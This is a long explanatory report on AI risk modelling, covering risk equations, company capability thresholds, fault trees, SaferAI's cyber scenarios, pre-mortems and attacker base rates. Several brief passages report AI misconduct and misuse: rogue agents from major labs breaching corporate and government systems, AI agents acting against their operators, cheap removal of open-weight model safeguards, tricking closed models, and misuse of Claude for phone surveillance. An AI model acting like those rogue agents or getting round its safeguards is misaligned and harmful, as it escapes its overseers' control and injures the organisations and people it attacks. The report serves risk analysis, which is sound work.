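# Building full AI risk scenarios: attacker incentives, societal friction, and the likelihood and timing of harm

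## What a full risk scenario contains, and why a capability test is not a risk estimate

Companies that build the most advanced AI systems test them for dangerous abilities before release. A tester may check whether a model can find an unknown flaw in well-defended software, or whether it helps a person with little training through a laboratory procedure. A high score is evidence that the system could help someone do damage, but much weaker evidence of how much damage will follow, because that also depends on who wants to cause harm, how often they try, what gets in their way and how quickly others respond.

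A full risk scenario traces the causal steps from an AI capability to a defined harm, including the actor, the motive, the obstacles and the response. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have long used such scenarios, but they are still rare in AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into scenario building, which lays out the causal steps, and risk estimation, which attaches a likelihood and a severity to them. It argues that both are necessary, because estimates made without scenarios miss much of the risk, and decision-makers need estimates to weigh the risk against costs and benefits.

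### The basic terms

A hazard is a possible source of harm. Harm is the resulting damage, such as people killed, money stolen or a hospital's computers put out of action. Risk, as defined in ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to safety standards, combines the probability of harm with its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) favours this definition over the broader one in ISO 31000, which also covers opportunities. Under the narrower definition, a capable model is a hazard, but its test score is not a risk estimate because it gives neither the probability nor the severity of harm.

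A threat actor is the person, group, state or AI system whose actions would turn a capability into harm. The definition includes AI systems because in some scenarios a model acts against its operators' wishes, with no human attacker.

Baseline risk is the risk that would exist without the AI system under assessment. For example, people forged invoices long before chatbots, and losses from that fraud would continue without them. Marginal risk is what the AI system adds to the baseline. Uplift is the improvement AI makes to one actor's chance of success, speed, number of attempts or choice of targets. Uplift alone doesn't determine marginal risk, which also depends on how many actors attempt harm. A tiny uplift to thousands of active criminals may therefore add a lot more harm than a very large uplift to someone who never tries, which adds none.

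The size of an uplift also depends on the baseline. Some biology tests compare people who use a model with people who use only internet search. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) gives this design as an example of measuring risk directly. For novel biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline. If the 2023 models already helped, the same system would show a larger uplift over internet search than over those models.

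### The risk equation

The simplest way to put the pieces together is a multiplication:

Expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

In an invented example, 50 people are willing to try a certain kind of fraud, each tries twice a year, 3% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victims $1 million. The expected loss is 50 × 2 × 3% × $1 million = $3 million a year. The first two factors multiplied together give the attempt rate, here 100 attempts a year, of which three succeed on average.

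Now suppose a developer tests a new model and finds that it doubles the chance of success. The developer can replace 3% with 6%, and report an expected harm of $6 million, half of it marginal risk, only if everyone uses the model and nothing else changes. The table holds the test result fixed and varies the other assumptions (all figures are invented).

| Case | Actors | Attempts each | Success rate | Harm per success | Expected harm per year |
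|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 50 | 2 | 3% | $1 million | $3 million |
| Success doubles, nothing else changes | 50 | 2 | 6% | $1 million | $6 million |
| Easier success attracts 100 more actors | 150 | 2 | 6% | $1 million | $18 million |
| Only ten of the fifty use the system | 50 | 2 | 6% for ten, 3% for forty | $1 million | $3.6 million |
| Victims use AI too and limit each loss | 50 | 2 | 6% | $0.4 million | $2.4 million |

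The developer would have the same laboratory result in each of the last four rows, but the marginal risk ranges from an increase of $15 million to a decrease of $0.6 million.

Even the 6% is doubtful, because a test usually covers only one step of an attempt, and the attempt needs every step to succeed. Suppose the fraud has two steps, with success chances of 30% and 10%, which gives the original 3%. Doubling the first to 60% gives 6% overall only if the extra people who get through it do as well at the second step as the others did. If they needed help with the first step because they are unskilled, they may well fail at the second, and much of the gain disappears. The probability for each step therefore has to be the chance that it succeeds given that the earlier steps have succeeded.

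### How likely, how large, and when

An expected loss is a useful summary, but a decision-maker also needs to know how likely a loss is and how large it could be. An expected loss of $3 million a year could come from the 100 fraud attempts above, or from a single attempt each year with a 0.1% chance of causing $3 billion in damage. If the fraud attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success in a year is about 95%, compared with 0.1% for the single attempt.

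An analyst therefore has to define the harm before estimating how likely it is. When the model doubles the success rate of the frauds, the expected number of successes doubles from three to six, but the chance of at least one success rises only from about 95% to 99.8%. An analyst who asked only whether any fraud would succeed would miss most of the effect.

Severity therefore needs its own scale, and limits on risk should refer to both severity and likelihood. Caputo and colleagues give the example of a regulator that might accept an 85% chance of relatively insignificant harm and a 1% chance of serious harm, but refuse a 95% chance of the insignificant harm or a 5% chance of the serious one.

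The third question is when harm would occur. The equation describes one year, and its factors can change at different times. A model may pass a test this spring, while criminals take another year to build it into their work and banks change their payment checks in the meantime. The date a capability appears is an input to a forecast of harm, and the harm may come much later or in a different form.

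### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

Most companies do not use the risk equation to make their decisions. After the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, twelve of them published safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage severe risks from their models. These frameworks usually use an "if-then" rule: if a model reaches a specified level of capability, the company must have specified safeguards in place before it continues.

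OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two capability levels. A model with High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework* itself, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and a Critical model also needs safeguards during development.

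In August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra, a model then in development, and it paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical if it can independently discover unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. That definition does not depend on how many people would use these abilities.

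Some thresholds contain part of a scenario. Anthropic's threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, and weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It specifies a kind of actor and a kind of harm, but not how many such people want a weapon, how many would try, or where they would fail.

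Companies have good reasons to rely on capability tests. They can test their own models before release, but they can't count would-be attackers. Caputo and colleagues note that capability tests are relatively simple to run and avoid the uncertainty of estimating likelihood and severity. If a harm would be irreversible, waiting for attack statistics would also mean acting too late to prevent it. A capability threshold is useful as a warning even without an estimate of how much damage would follow.

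Problems arise when people treat a capability threshold as a risk estimate. Touzet and colleagues call capability scores "input parameters to a risk model, not the output". Citing Lukošiūtė and Swanda's work on cyber evaluations, they note that the scores leave out factors such as attacker behaviour and the particular target. Tests can also mismeasure capability itself. Caputo and colleagues warn that tests give only a lower bound on what a system can do, and may miss risks where a model's abilities are uneven.

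A threshold and a risk estimate may need different tests. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists the intention to draw out a model's full capabilities as one of those elements. That suits a threshold, which serves as an alarm, but someone estimating harm also needs to know how much of that capability a particular group of criminals would draw out, given its skills and budget.

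### Who now asks for scenarios

The clearest demand comes from the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to comply with parts of the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code applies to providers of the most advanced models, which the drafters expected to be about 5 to 15 companies. All signatories must assess four "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks.

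Measure 2.2 requires a signatory to develop "appropriate" scenarios for each systemic risk it identifies. The number of scenarios and their level of detail must also be "appropriate", which leaves the signatory considerable discretion. Measure 3.3 requires it to model the risk, which, according to the glossary, means specifying the pathways through which the risk might materialise. The signatory must use at least state-of-the-art methods, build on the scenarios from Measure 2.2 and take account of the evidence it has gathered, which may include past incidents, expert interviews and model tests. Measure 3.4 then requires it to estimate the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a numerical range or a word such as "moderate".

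The drafters' list of possible risk sources does include the potential number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors, and the vulnerability of the environment that a model might affect. Scenarios also shape the tests, because evaluators must be at least as skilled at drawing out a model's abilities as the misusers in the relevant scenario.

However, under Measure 4.1, companies use tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and for the four named risks they must define those tiers by model capabilities. They may add risk estimates, and they must consider their scenario analysis when they decide, but the tiers can still be based on capabilities alone. Under Measure 1.1, companies also estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier they have reached so far. This estimate covers when a capability will arrive rather than when harm will occur.

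Outsiders may see little of this work. Companies report their risk assessments to the EU's AI Office but must publish only a summary, and only where one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. California law requires large developers to publish their frameworks, and OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* as a separate document to address legal duties like these.

### What companies have published

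*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Only Meta and xAI had published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways. In one of Meta's scenarios, an attacker automates a complete break-in at a company with fully patched software, to hold it to ransom or steal its trade secrets, perhaps for much less than the black-market price of such a service. xAI lists five steps in designing a biological or chemical weapon with AI.

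These scenarios have a goal and a route, but none of the twelve companies gave probability or severity scores for its risk models. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. Ten of the twelve scored 10% or less on tracking changes outside their own models, such as shifts in what attackers can do.

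Stelling and colleagues also found that OpenAI and Anthropic had reserved the option to judge their safeguards against those of competitors. This amounts to measuring marginal risk from a baseline that includes rival models, which allows small increases to accumulate. Suppose five companies in turn each release a model that raises the expected harm by 10% over what was already available. Each company can call its own contribution small, but together they raise the invented $3 million in expected harm to about $4.8 million.

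There are reasons to be cautious about the low scores. The reviewers work at SaferAI, an AI risk organisation, and took their criteria from an earlier SaferAI proposal that they call aspirational. They read only the frameworks, so a company with good unpublished analysis would still score badly. They assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced.

Anthropic's current version, in force since July 2026, still has a table of capability thresholds and matching safeguards. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It has also added regular Risk Reports that combine capabilities, threat models and safeguards into an overall assessment. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) works through specific pathways by which a misaligned model could cause harm, which is considerably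 closer to a full scenario than a threshold table is. Many of its main claims are verbal grades such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely", so readers have to guess what probabilities are meant.

OpenAI is also changing its approach. In August 2026, it announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes a safety review before each new stage of development and deployment, and the introduction of safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Touzet and colleagues think safety cases are valuable but cannot replace risk modelling, because they are not designed to cover the possible scenarios or to estimate how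 likely and severe each one is.

Capability thresholds leave out most of what determines motive and friction. Motive is an actor's reason to make an attempt and to choose one target or method over another. Friction includes the practical obstacles the actor faces, such as a lack of skills, materials, money or secrecy. It also includes societal friction, which is anything in institutions, markets, law and defence that slows the use of a technology or limits its effects. An estimate that omits either motive or friction can be too high or too low.

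## Choosing scenarios and laying out the steps from capability to harm

An analyst has to define a scenario before estimating how likely it is. This usually means choosing the harm and the unit for measuring it, then an actor, a target and a method, and then writing down the steps that lead to the harm. SaferAI has published a detailed example for cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack.

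### Defining the harm

Companies set very different thresholds for severe harm. xAI's framework, which Stelling and colleagues quote, focuses on requests that carry a real risk of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. A cyberattack on a power grid that killed 300 people and cost $5 billion would meet xAI's threshold, but would probably fall short of OpenAI's, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The two companies could therefore agree about what attackers are likely to do and still give very different probabilities of "severe harm".

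The unit used to measure harm also matters. SaferAI's cyber report measures all nine scenarios in US dollars of damage per year, although it acknowledges that cyberattacks can also cause psychological harm, ruin reputations or kill people. A common unit lets analysts compare invoice fraud with sabotage at a power station. But they must also either put a dollar value on deaths or leave them out, and deaths may be what people care about most in the sabotage case.

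### Choosing the actor, target and method

SaferAI describes each attack by its actor, its target and its type, which it calls the "vector". For actors, it borrows a scale from the research organisation RAND that runs from OC1, attempts by hobbyists, to OC5, the top-priority operations of the most capable states. For targets, it starts from the official American and British lists of critical infrastructure sectors. For vectors, it starts from seven categories, such as phishing and malware, in a study of real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Some of those categories cover only one stage of an attack (a phishing email does no damage until someone uses the access it provides), so the team worked with cybersecurity experts to turn them into complete attacks.

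The team also considered describing each attack by its intent and by how well the target defends itself. It dropped both because it reasoned that the defences follow from the target and the intent follows from the actor and vector. This is usually reasonable, but it can hide a difference in motive. The NotPetya attack of 2017 looked like ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, but its makers built it to destroy data, and paying did not help.

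In the method paper, these lists produce 560 possible combinations, which matches five levels of actor, seven vectors and the 16 sectors on the American list. That is too many to model in detail. SaferAI favoured attacks that have been common in the past. It removed near-duplicates, unrealistic attacks such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, and attacks where it expected AI to provide negligible uplift. Four cybersecurity experts helped refine the list over several rounds, which left nine scenarios.

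| | Actor | Target | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OC1 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Deceiving staff, including with fake business emails |
| 2 | OC2 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Buying stolen logins, then data theft and extortion |
| 3 | OC2 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Phishing and password-stealing malware, to sell the access to others |
| 4 | OC3 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Flooding a service with traffic until it fails |
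| 5 | OC3 | Small companies of the same kind | Ransomware, entering through internet-facing software |
| 6 | OC3 | Large companies of the same kind | Ransomware, entering through internet-facing software |
| 7 | OC4 | A small critical infrastructure facility | Sabotage, moving from office computers to industrial controls |
| 8 | OC4 | A large critical infrastructure facility | Sabotage, moving from office computers to industrial controls |
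| 9 | OC5 | Organisations of interest to foreign states | Espionage, using malware that changes its form |

The two ransomware scenarios differ only in the size of the victim, and so do the two sabotage scenarios. The team can compare each pair to see whether AI lets the same attackers take on larger and better-defended targets.

The selection rules also limit what we can conclude from the nine scenarios. Because SaferAI kept only attacks where it expected AI to help, its finding that AI helps in seven of them is poor evidence about cybercrime in general. Favouring common attacks biases the selection the other way, since the most worrying effect of AI might be an attack that nobody could carry out before. The method paper includes a few novel elements to try to correct for this. None of the nine scenarios targets transport or the emergency services, although both were on SaferAI's list of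 target types.

All nine scenarios also have human attackers. The Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) reports that rogue agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google breached hundreds of corporate and government systems this year. An analyst starting the list today would have good reason to add a scenario in which the AI system is the attacker.

### Working backward from the harm

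An analyst drawing a fault tree puts the unwanted outcome at the top, works out what would be enough to cause it, and then does the same for each cause until the causes are simple enough to estimate. In a nuclear plant, the unwanted outcome might be damage to the reactor core, with equipment failures, human errors and outside events below it. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of the technique.

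Logical joins connect the causes. SaferAI uses three:

- AND: the attacker must succeed at every branch.
- OR: success at any branch is enough, and the attacker can try all of them in the same attack.
- CHOICE: success at any branch is enough, but the attacker can try only one.

Here is a small tree for a ransomware attack, with invented numbers:

- Criminals are able to extort money from a company. They must do all of the following (AND):
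  - Get into the company's network, by one of two methods (CHOICE):
    - deceive an employee (20% chance of success)
    - use a flaw in internet-facing software (30%)
  - Reach the systems that hold important data (50%)
  - Gain something to bargain with, in at least one of two ways (OR):
    - lock the files (60%)
    - copy the files and threaten to publish them (50%)

If half of the criminals choose each way in, the chance of getting in is the average, 25%. The OR fails only if both branches fail, so if the branches are independent, its chance of success is 1 − (40% × 50%) = 80%. Multiplying the probabilities of the AND's three parts gives 25% × 50% × 80% = 10%.

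How the steps are joined matters as much as their percentages. If the analyst assumed that criminals try both ways of getting in against every victim, the CHOICE would become an OR, raising the chance of getting in to 44% and the chance of the whole attack succeeding to 17.6%. If the criminals instead needed to both lock and copy the files, the OR would become an AND, and the overall chance would fall to 3.75%. An expert who checked only the step percentages would not notice the difference between these trees.

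The tree also contains four routes to extortion, because there are two ways for the attacker to get in and two ways to gain bargaining power. Engineers call these routes minimal cut sets, meaning the smallest combinations of events sufficient to cause the top event, which here is extortion. All four include reaching the important systems, so a defence at that step weakens every route, while training employees to recognise deception weakens only two.

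The definition of harm determines where the tree should end. If the harm is the ransom that victims pay, the analyst has to add a step in which the victim decides to pay. If the harm is the total cost to the company, that step is unnecessary, because a company that refuses to pay still has to rebuild its systems.

### Working forward from a first event

An event tree runs in the opposite direction. It starts with a first event, such as a break-in, and branches wherever a defence could work or fail. Suppose, again with invented figures, that criminals break into 100 companies. Sixty notice in time and spend $10,000 each on cleaning up. The criminals lock the files of the other forty. Thirty of those restore their files from backups at a cost of $100,000 each, while the remaining ten have no working backups and lose $1 million each. The total loss is $13.6 million.

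A fault tree for losses of $1 million would trace how the ten worst cases came about and leave out the other $3.6 million in losses. The event tree includes the smaller losses and makes it easy to see what a defence is worth. If five of the ten worst-hit companies had kept working backups, the total would have fallen by $4.5 million. But this event tree begins after the break-in, so it doesn't cover how criminals get in or how many try. A full risk scenario usually requires reasoning backward to find the routes to a harm and forward to find how far the damage spreads.

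### Using a standard list of attack stages

In their cyber report, Murray and colleagues decided against drawing a detailed tree for one typical company network and treating it as representative of all similar companies. They did so because AI may help more against some networks than others, there is little data about particular network designs, and experts might be unable to estimate all the separate numbers a detailed tree needs.

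Instead, they used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how attackers behave. The version they used has 14 "tactics", or attacker objectives, such as getting initial access, moving from one machine to others, and taking data out. Each tactic has several "techniques", which are particular ways to achieve it. They chose ATT&CK over Lockheed Martin's simpler Cyber Kill Chain because ATT&CK's larger set of categories can describe both a hobbyist's short attack and a state's long one.

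ATT&CK is a catalogue, though, and real attackers may skip tactics, repeat them or use them in a different order. To simplify this, the model includes only the tactics whose failure would ruin the attack, and experts give one probability that covers every use of each tactic. The model also treats each tactic as either a success or a failure. This keeps it manageable but ignores partial success, such as the damage done by thieves who copy only half of a customer database.

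SaferAI also tries to avoid counting the same obstacle twice. Suppose security software stops half of all attacks, and the experts have already allowed for this when estimating how often attackers spread through a network. Adding a separate 50% chance of avoiding detection would wrongly halve the estimate again. So SaferAI sometimes leaves out the tactic of evading defences, or sets its chance of success to 100%. It sometimes treats preparation the same way, because attackers who fail to prepare never launch an attack, which already lowers the number of attempts.

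Jackson and colleagues point out a more basic limitation of these cybersecurity frameworks. The designers had human attackers in mind, and the frameworks don't account for AI systems that carry out attacks themselves, or for abilities that change quickly enough to make a previously safe weakness exploitable.

### How finely to divide the steps

In the method paper, Murray and colleagues generally keep splitting a step until an expert could estimate each part and the parts capture the different ways AI might help. In the ransomware tree, for example, AI might be much better at writing a deceptive email than at finding a software flaw, so it makes sense to estimate the two separately.

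The authors have several reasons to stop splitting steps earlier. A step that almost always succeeds isn't worth splitting, because the details will hardly change the result. A technique that helps the attacker but isn't necessary should be left out, since treating it as a requirement makes the attack look harder than it is. When attackers' methods are unknown or highly varied, as with state hackers, the authors keep a broad step such as "initial access" rather than invent details. They also leave a step whole if there is good data on how often it succeeds but not on how it succeeds. They avoid steps whose outcome would determine which path the attacker takes next, because these create dependencies that complicate the calculation.

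Smaller steps give experts fewer things to weigh at once, and they are easier to match with capability tests, since most tests are narrow too. A detailed model can also show which steps are bottlenecks. SaferAI looks for these mainly through probabilities, whereas Google DeepMind, in its analysis of cyberattacks, looks for the steps that require the most resources from attackers.

The main disadvantage of a detailed model is that it can miss routes that a broad estimate would include. Suppose incident records show that one type of criminal gets into 25% of the companies it targets. An analyst replaces this figure with separate estimates for deceiving employees and exploiting software, but forgets that some criminals buy stolen passwords. The new estimate might come to 15%, even if both of its parts are accurate.

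Experts who estimate different steps of a scenario may also picture different attacks. One might imagine a criminal who spends months deceiving an employee, while the expert estimating the next step imagines someone in a hurry. Multiplying their estimates then gives a probability for an attack that neither of them had in mind.

Including many unnecessary steps can make the overall estimate much too low. Ten steps with a 90% chance each give an overall chance of about 35%. If three of the ten are not required, the correct figure is about 48%. Analysts can guard against this error by estimating an important step both as a whole and from its parts. If the two figures disagree, they should look for a missing route or a requirement that doesn't belong.

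### A broader search for hazards

SaferAI's procedure works well for attacks that people already know how to describe, but less well for harms that have no attacker or that nobody has thought of yet. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from the AI system instead. They argue that evaluators using current methods often test selectively, with undocumented assumptions about which risks matter, and rarely make a serious attempt to cover all pathways to harm.

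In their framework, the assessor examines a system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its "affordances" (what it can access and act on, such as software tools) and the parts of society it might affect, then considers how these combine and whether any of them is a bottleneck. Hazards can come from incompetence as well as competence. A model that knows chemistry could injure a student with a wrong answer or help a poisoner with a correct one.

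The assessor then traces pathways forward from the system's features to possible harms, and backward from a part of society to the features that could damage it. For each pathway, the assessor chooses broad bands of likelihood and severity, because there is too little data for precise figures. According to SaferAI's method paper, the likelihood calculation multiplies the probability that the capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that harm follows from the misuse. With invented values of 50%, 10% and 1%, the result is 0.05%. The last probability has to cover every practical obstacle between misuse and harm, whereas SaferAI would estimate those steps separately.

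Murray and colleagues object that this search is systematic but could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. That seems a fair criticism, though it applies mainly to analysts who want a detailed model of every scenario. Jackson and colleagues call the framework "robust and defensible" and think more detailed methods could build on it. Wisakanto and Murray are among those colleagues, so this isn't an independent verdict. A more convincing test would be to give the same system to several teams and see whether those using the framework found serious hazards that the others missed.

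Examining one system closely can also eliminate scenarios. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (2026) describes an expert workshop on a specific AI-enabled biological technology. At the time, policy discussions often raised the concern that such tools could help people design more dangerous pathogens. When participants planned from a malicious actor's point of view, they found that using the AI made their plans more complex and less efficient than simpler alternatives. The finding applies only to that technology and scenario, and it came from planning on paper. But it shows why an analyst should check whether a sensible attacker would want the AI's help.

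### Pre-mortems

In a pre-mortem, participants assume that a disaster has already happened and explain how it came about. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the exercise for business projects, where it helps people voice doubts about a plan they are expected to support. For AI risk, it is a quick way to find routes from capability to harm, including ones that involve ordinary mistakes.

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, applies the idea to cyber, biological and chemical terrorism. It examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an attack, and ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions.

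Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Belfer paper, told the Harvard Gazette that it defines a major event as a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The authors took these thresholds from certain laws on advanced AI. The death threshold is half of xAI's, so the Belfer definition would include some attacks that xAI's would not.

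Casper expects the AI system in such an attack to be either an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, or a poorly protected closed model, which people can use only through its developer. Attackers would have to trick a closed model into helping them. Its developer can make this difficult by training the model to refuse, monitoring its inputs and outputs, and watching for suspicious users. Casper thinks a developer that uses all the available safeguards can make its model very, though not perfectly, secure against consistent misuse.

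Open-weight models give an attacker more options. The attacker might use one as it is, remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars at most, or download a version whose safeguards someone else has already removed. Casper says that a search of Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing such models, turns up about 15,000 of these "uncensored" versions. They are therefore easy to find, but the count doesn't indicate how many are capable enough to help with a major attack. Casper also estimates that open models trail closed ones by about six months, so he thinks an open model could match the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas.

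This is a plausible account of where a disaster would come from, but it is much less useful for judging how likely one is, because a pre-mortem starts by assuming that the disaster happened. A person could be 90% sure that any major attack would involve an open or poorly protected model, and still think the chance of such an attack next year was 1%, or 30%. Casper does believe that something will eventually happen, and that there are credible risks within months or a year or two, if not already. He bases this on how AI capabilities have spread, but acknowledges that biological and chemical attacks are more uncertain because there is less open research and no major incident so far.

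Starting from a single large event also leaves out harm that builds up slowly. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. Ten additional attacks that each killed ten people would cause 100 deaths, but none would count as a major event under the Belfer threshold.

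### Reviewing a finished scenario

A detailed scenario can seem more likely than a vague one even though every added detail makes it less likely. Psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described a woman called Linda, who had been concerned with social justice as a student, and asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. In one version of the experiment, 85% of 142 students chose the second answer. That answer cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

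Experts make this mistake too. In 1982, the two psychologists asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to completely suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. One group gave an average estimate of 0.14%. Another group, asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension, gave an average of 0.47%. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, so the longer story seemed more likely even though it was a special case of the shorter one.

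Scenario builders are especially prone to this error because they have to supply details. A reviewer can test for it by removing some of them. For a scenario in which a criminal gang uses an open-weight model to shut down a water company, the reviewer can ask a separate group of experts how likely it is that anyone shuts down a water company by any means. If the specific scenario gets the higher number, at least one of the estimates is wrong. Asking how many times something would happen in 100 similar cases also helps, since Tversky and Kahneman found the error to be much less common when they asked about numbers of people.

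An analyst can also make the opposite mistake of working out one route carefully and treating its probability as the probability of the harm. Suppose there are five independent routes to the same disaster, each with a 2% chance of succeeding in a given year. The chance of disaster that year is about 9.6%, so someone who studied only one route would underestimate it by almost a factor of five. They would also overestimate the value of blocking that route, because blocking it would only reduce the total to about 7.8%.

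If a tree contains only AND joins, the analyst may have missed alternative routes. The reviewer can suppose that each step in turn is impossible and consider what a determined attacker would do instead. The reviewer should also look for routes outside the analyst's starting categories. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should give conventional terrorist attacks similar importance to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. A terrorist who gives up on making a pathogen may turn to a conventional weapon, and a scenario list limited to cyber, biological and chemical attacks would miss this.

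Other scenarios end too early, when the model gives a dangerous answer, although people come to harm only if someone acts on that answer and succeeds. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) avoids this by dividing a threat into use, initial harm and impact. In its cyberterrorism example, a small group uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, which goes offline or suffers lasting damage. The loss of healthcare, energy or communications may then lead to deaths, economic damage or international conflict.

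A reviewer can tell that a scenario ends too early if its last step doesn't include a victim and an amount of harm in the chosen unit. If the last step is "the model provides instructions", the analyst has left out everything the attacker still has to do, and anyone who treats the instructions as the harm will overestimate the risk. Ending at the initial harm can make the estimate too high or too low. A hospital with a working generator may get through a power cut safely, but a long power cut may also stop the water pumps and the telephones.

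Reviewers may find it easier to spot a bad number than a missing branch. SaferAI tested one of its expert reviewers by secretly changing three of the twelve probabilities he was due to check, along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. The result is encouraging, although the test involved only one person and three numbers. A useful follow-up would be to delete an entire branch from the tree and see whether a reviewer notices.

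## Estimating who would try, and how often

After writing down the steps of a scenario, the analyst estimates the attempt rate, which is how many actors would start on those steps and how often. This involves listing the kinds of actor who might cause the harm and working out what each wants. The analyst then looks for a base rate (how often comparable people have tried comparable things) and asks how AI would change it. There is a long record of ordinary fraud, but there may be none for the attacks that worry people most, in which case the estimate depends heavily on assumptions about motive.

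As an illustration, suppose an AI system gives 1 million people the ability to carry out a certain attack. If one in a million of them tries each year, there will be about one attempt a year. If the rate is one in 100 million, there will be about one a century. A capability test would give the same result in both cases, and an analyst who assumed that everyone capable of the attack was willing to carry it out would count a million attackers in both.

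People leave many dangerous abilities unused. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) cites adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as photographs, with small calculated changes that make an AI system misread them. The landmark 2013 paper on them has more than 18,000 citations, and researchers have shown that such attacks could fool self-driving cars and malware detectors. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda say there are no documented cases of criminals using such calculated changes to do harm. Attackers who want to fool a camera usually do something simpler, such as wearing a mask.

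The opposite mistake is to assume that attempts will stay at their historical level. Suppose that before the AI system existed, only 10,000 specialists could carry out the attack, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year. Over 50 years, the expected number of attempts is 0.5, and there is about a 60% chance of seeing none. If AI then makes another million people capable, and they are as willing as the specialists were, there will be about one attempt a year. An analyst who saw no attempts in those 50 years might still put the rate at zero.

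A record with no attempts is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose none of 10,000 specialists attempts an attack in 50 years. That is 500,000 person-years of observation (one person observed for one year is one person-year). When there have been no attempts, a common rule of thumb puts the 95% upper limit on the rate at three divided by the number of person-years, which here is six attempts per million person-years. The record therefore can't rule out six attempts a year among a million newly capable people.

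### What each actor wants

Motive determines which historical record is relevant. An analyst might start from a list like this one:

| Actor | Usual aim | Where to look for a base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals | Money | Police reports, insurance claims, ransom payments |
| State agencies and their contractors | Secrets, influence, control of opponents | Published investigations of past operations |
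| Politically motivated hackers | Publicity, damage to an opponent | Incident reports |
| Terrorist groups and lone attackers | Attention, political change, occasionally mass death | Databases of attacks and foiled plots |
| AI agents acting against their operators' wishes | Completing a task or getting a high score | No long record exists |

Most of these actors appear in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, mainly targeted Ukrainian officials and drone technology. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, stole customer data and threatened to publish it unless the victims paid. A consultant who probably worked with Mali's intelligence service used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to build a phone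 surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards.

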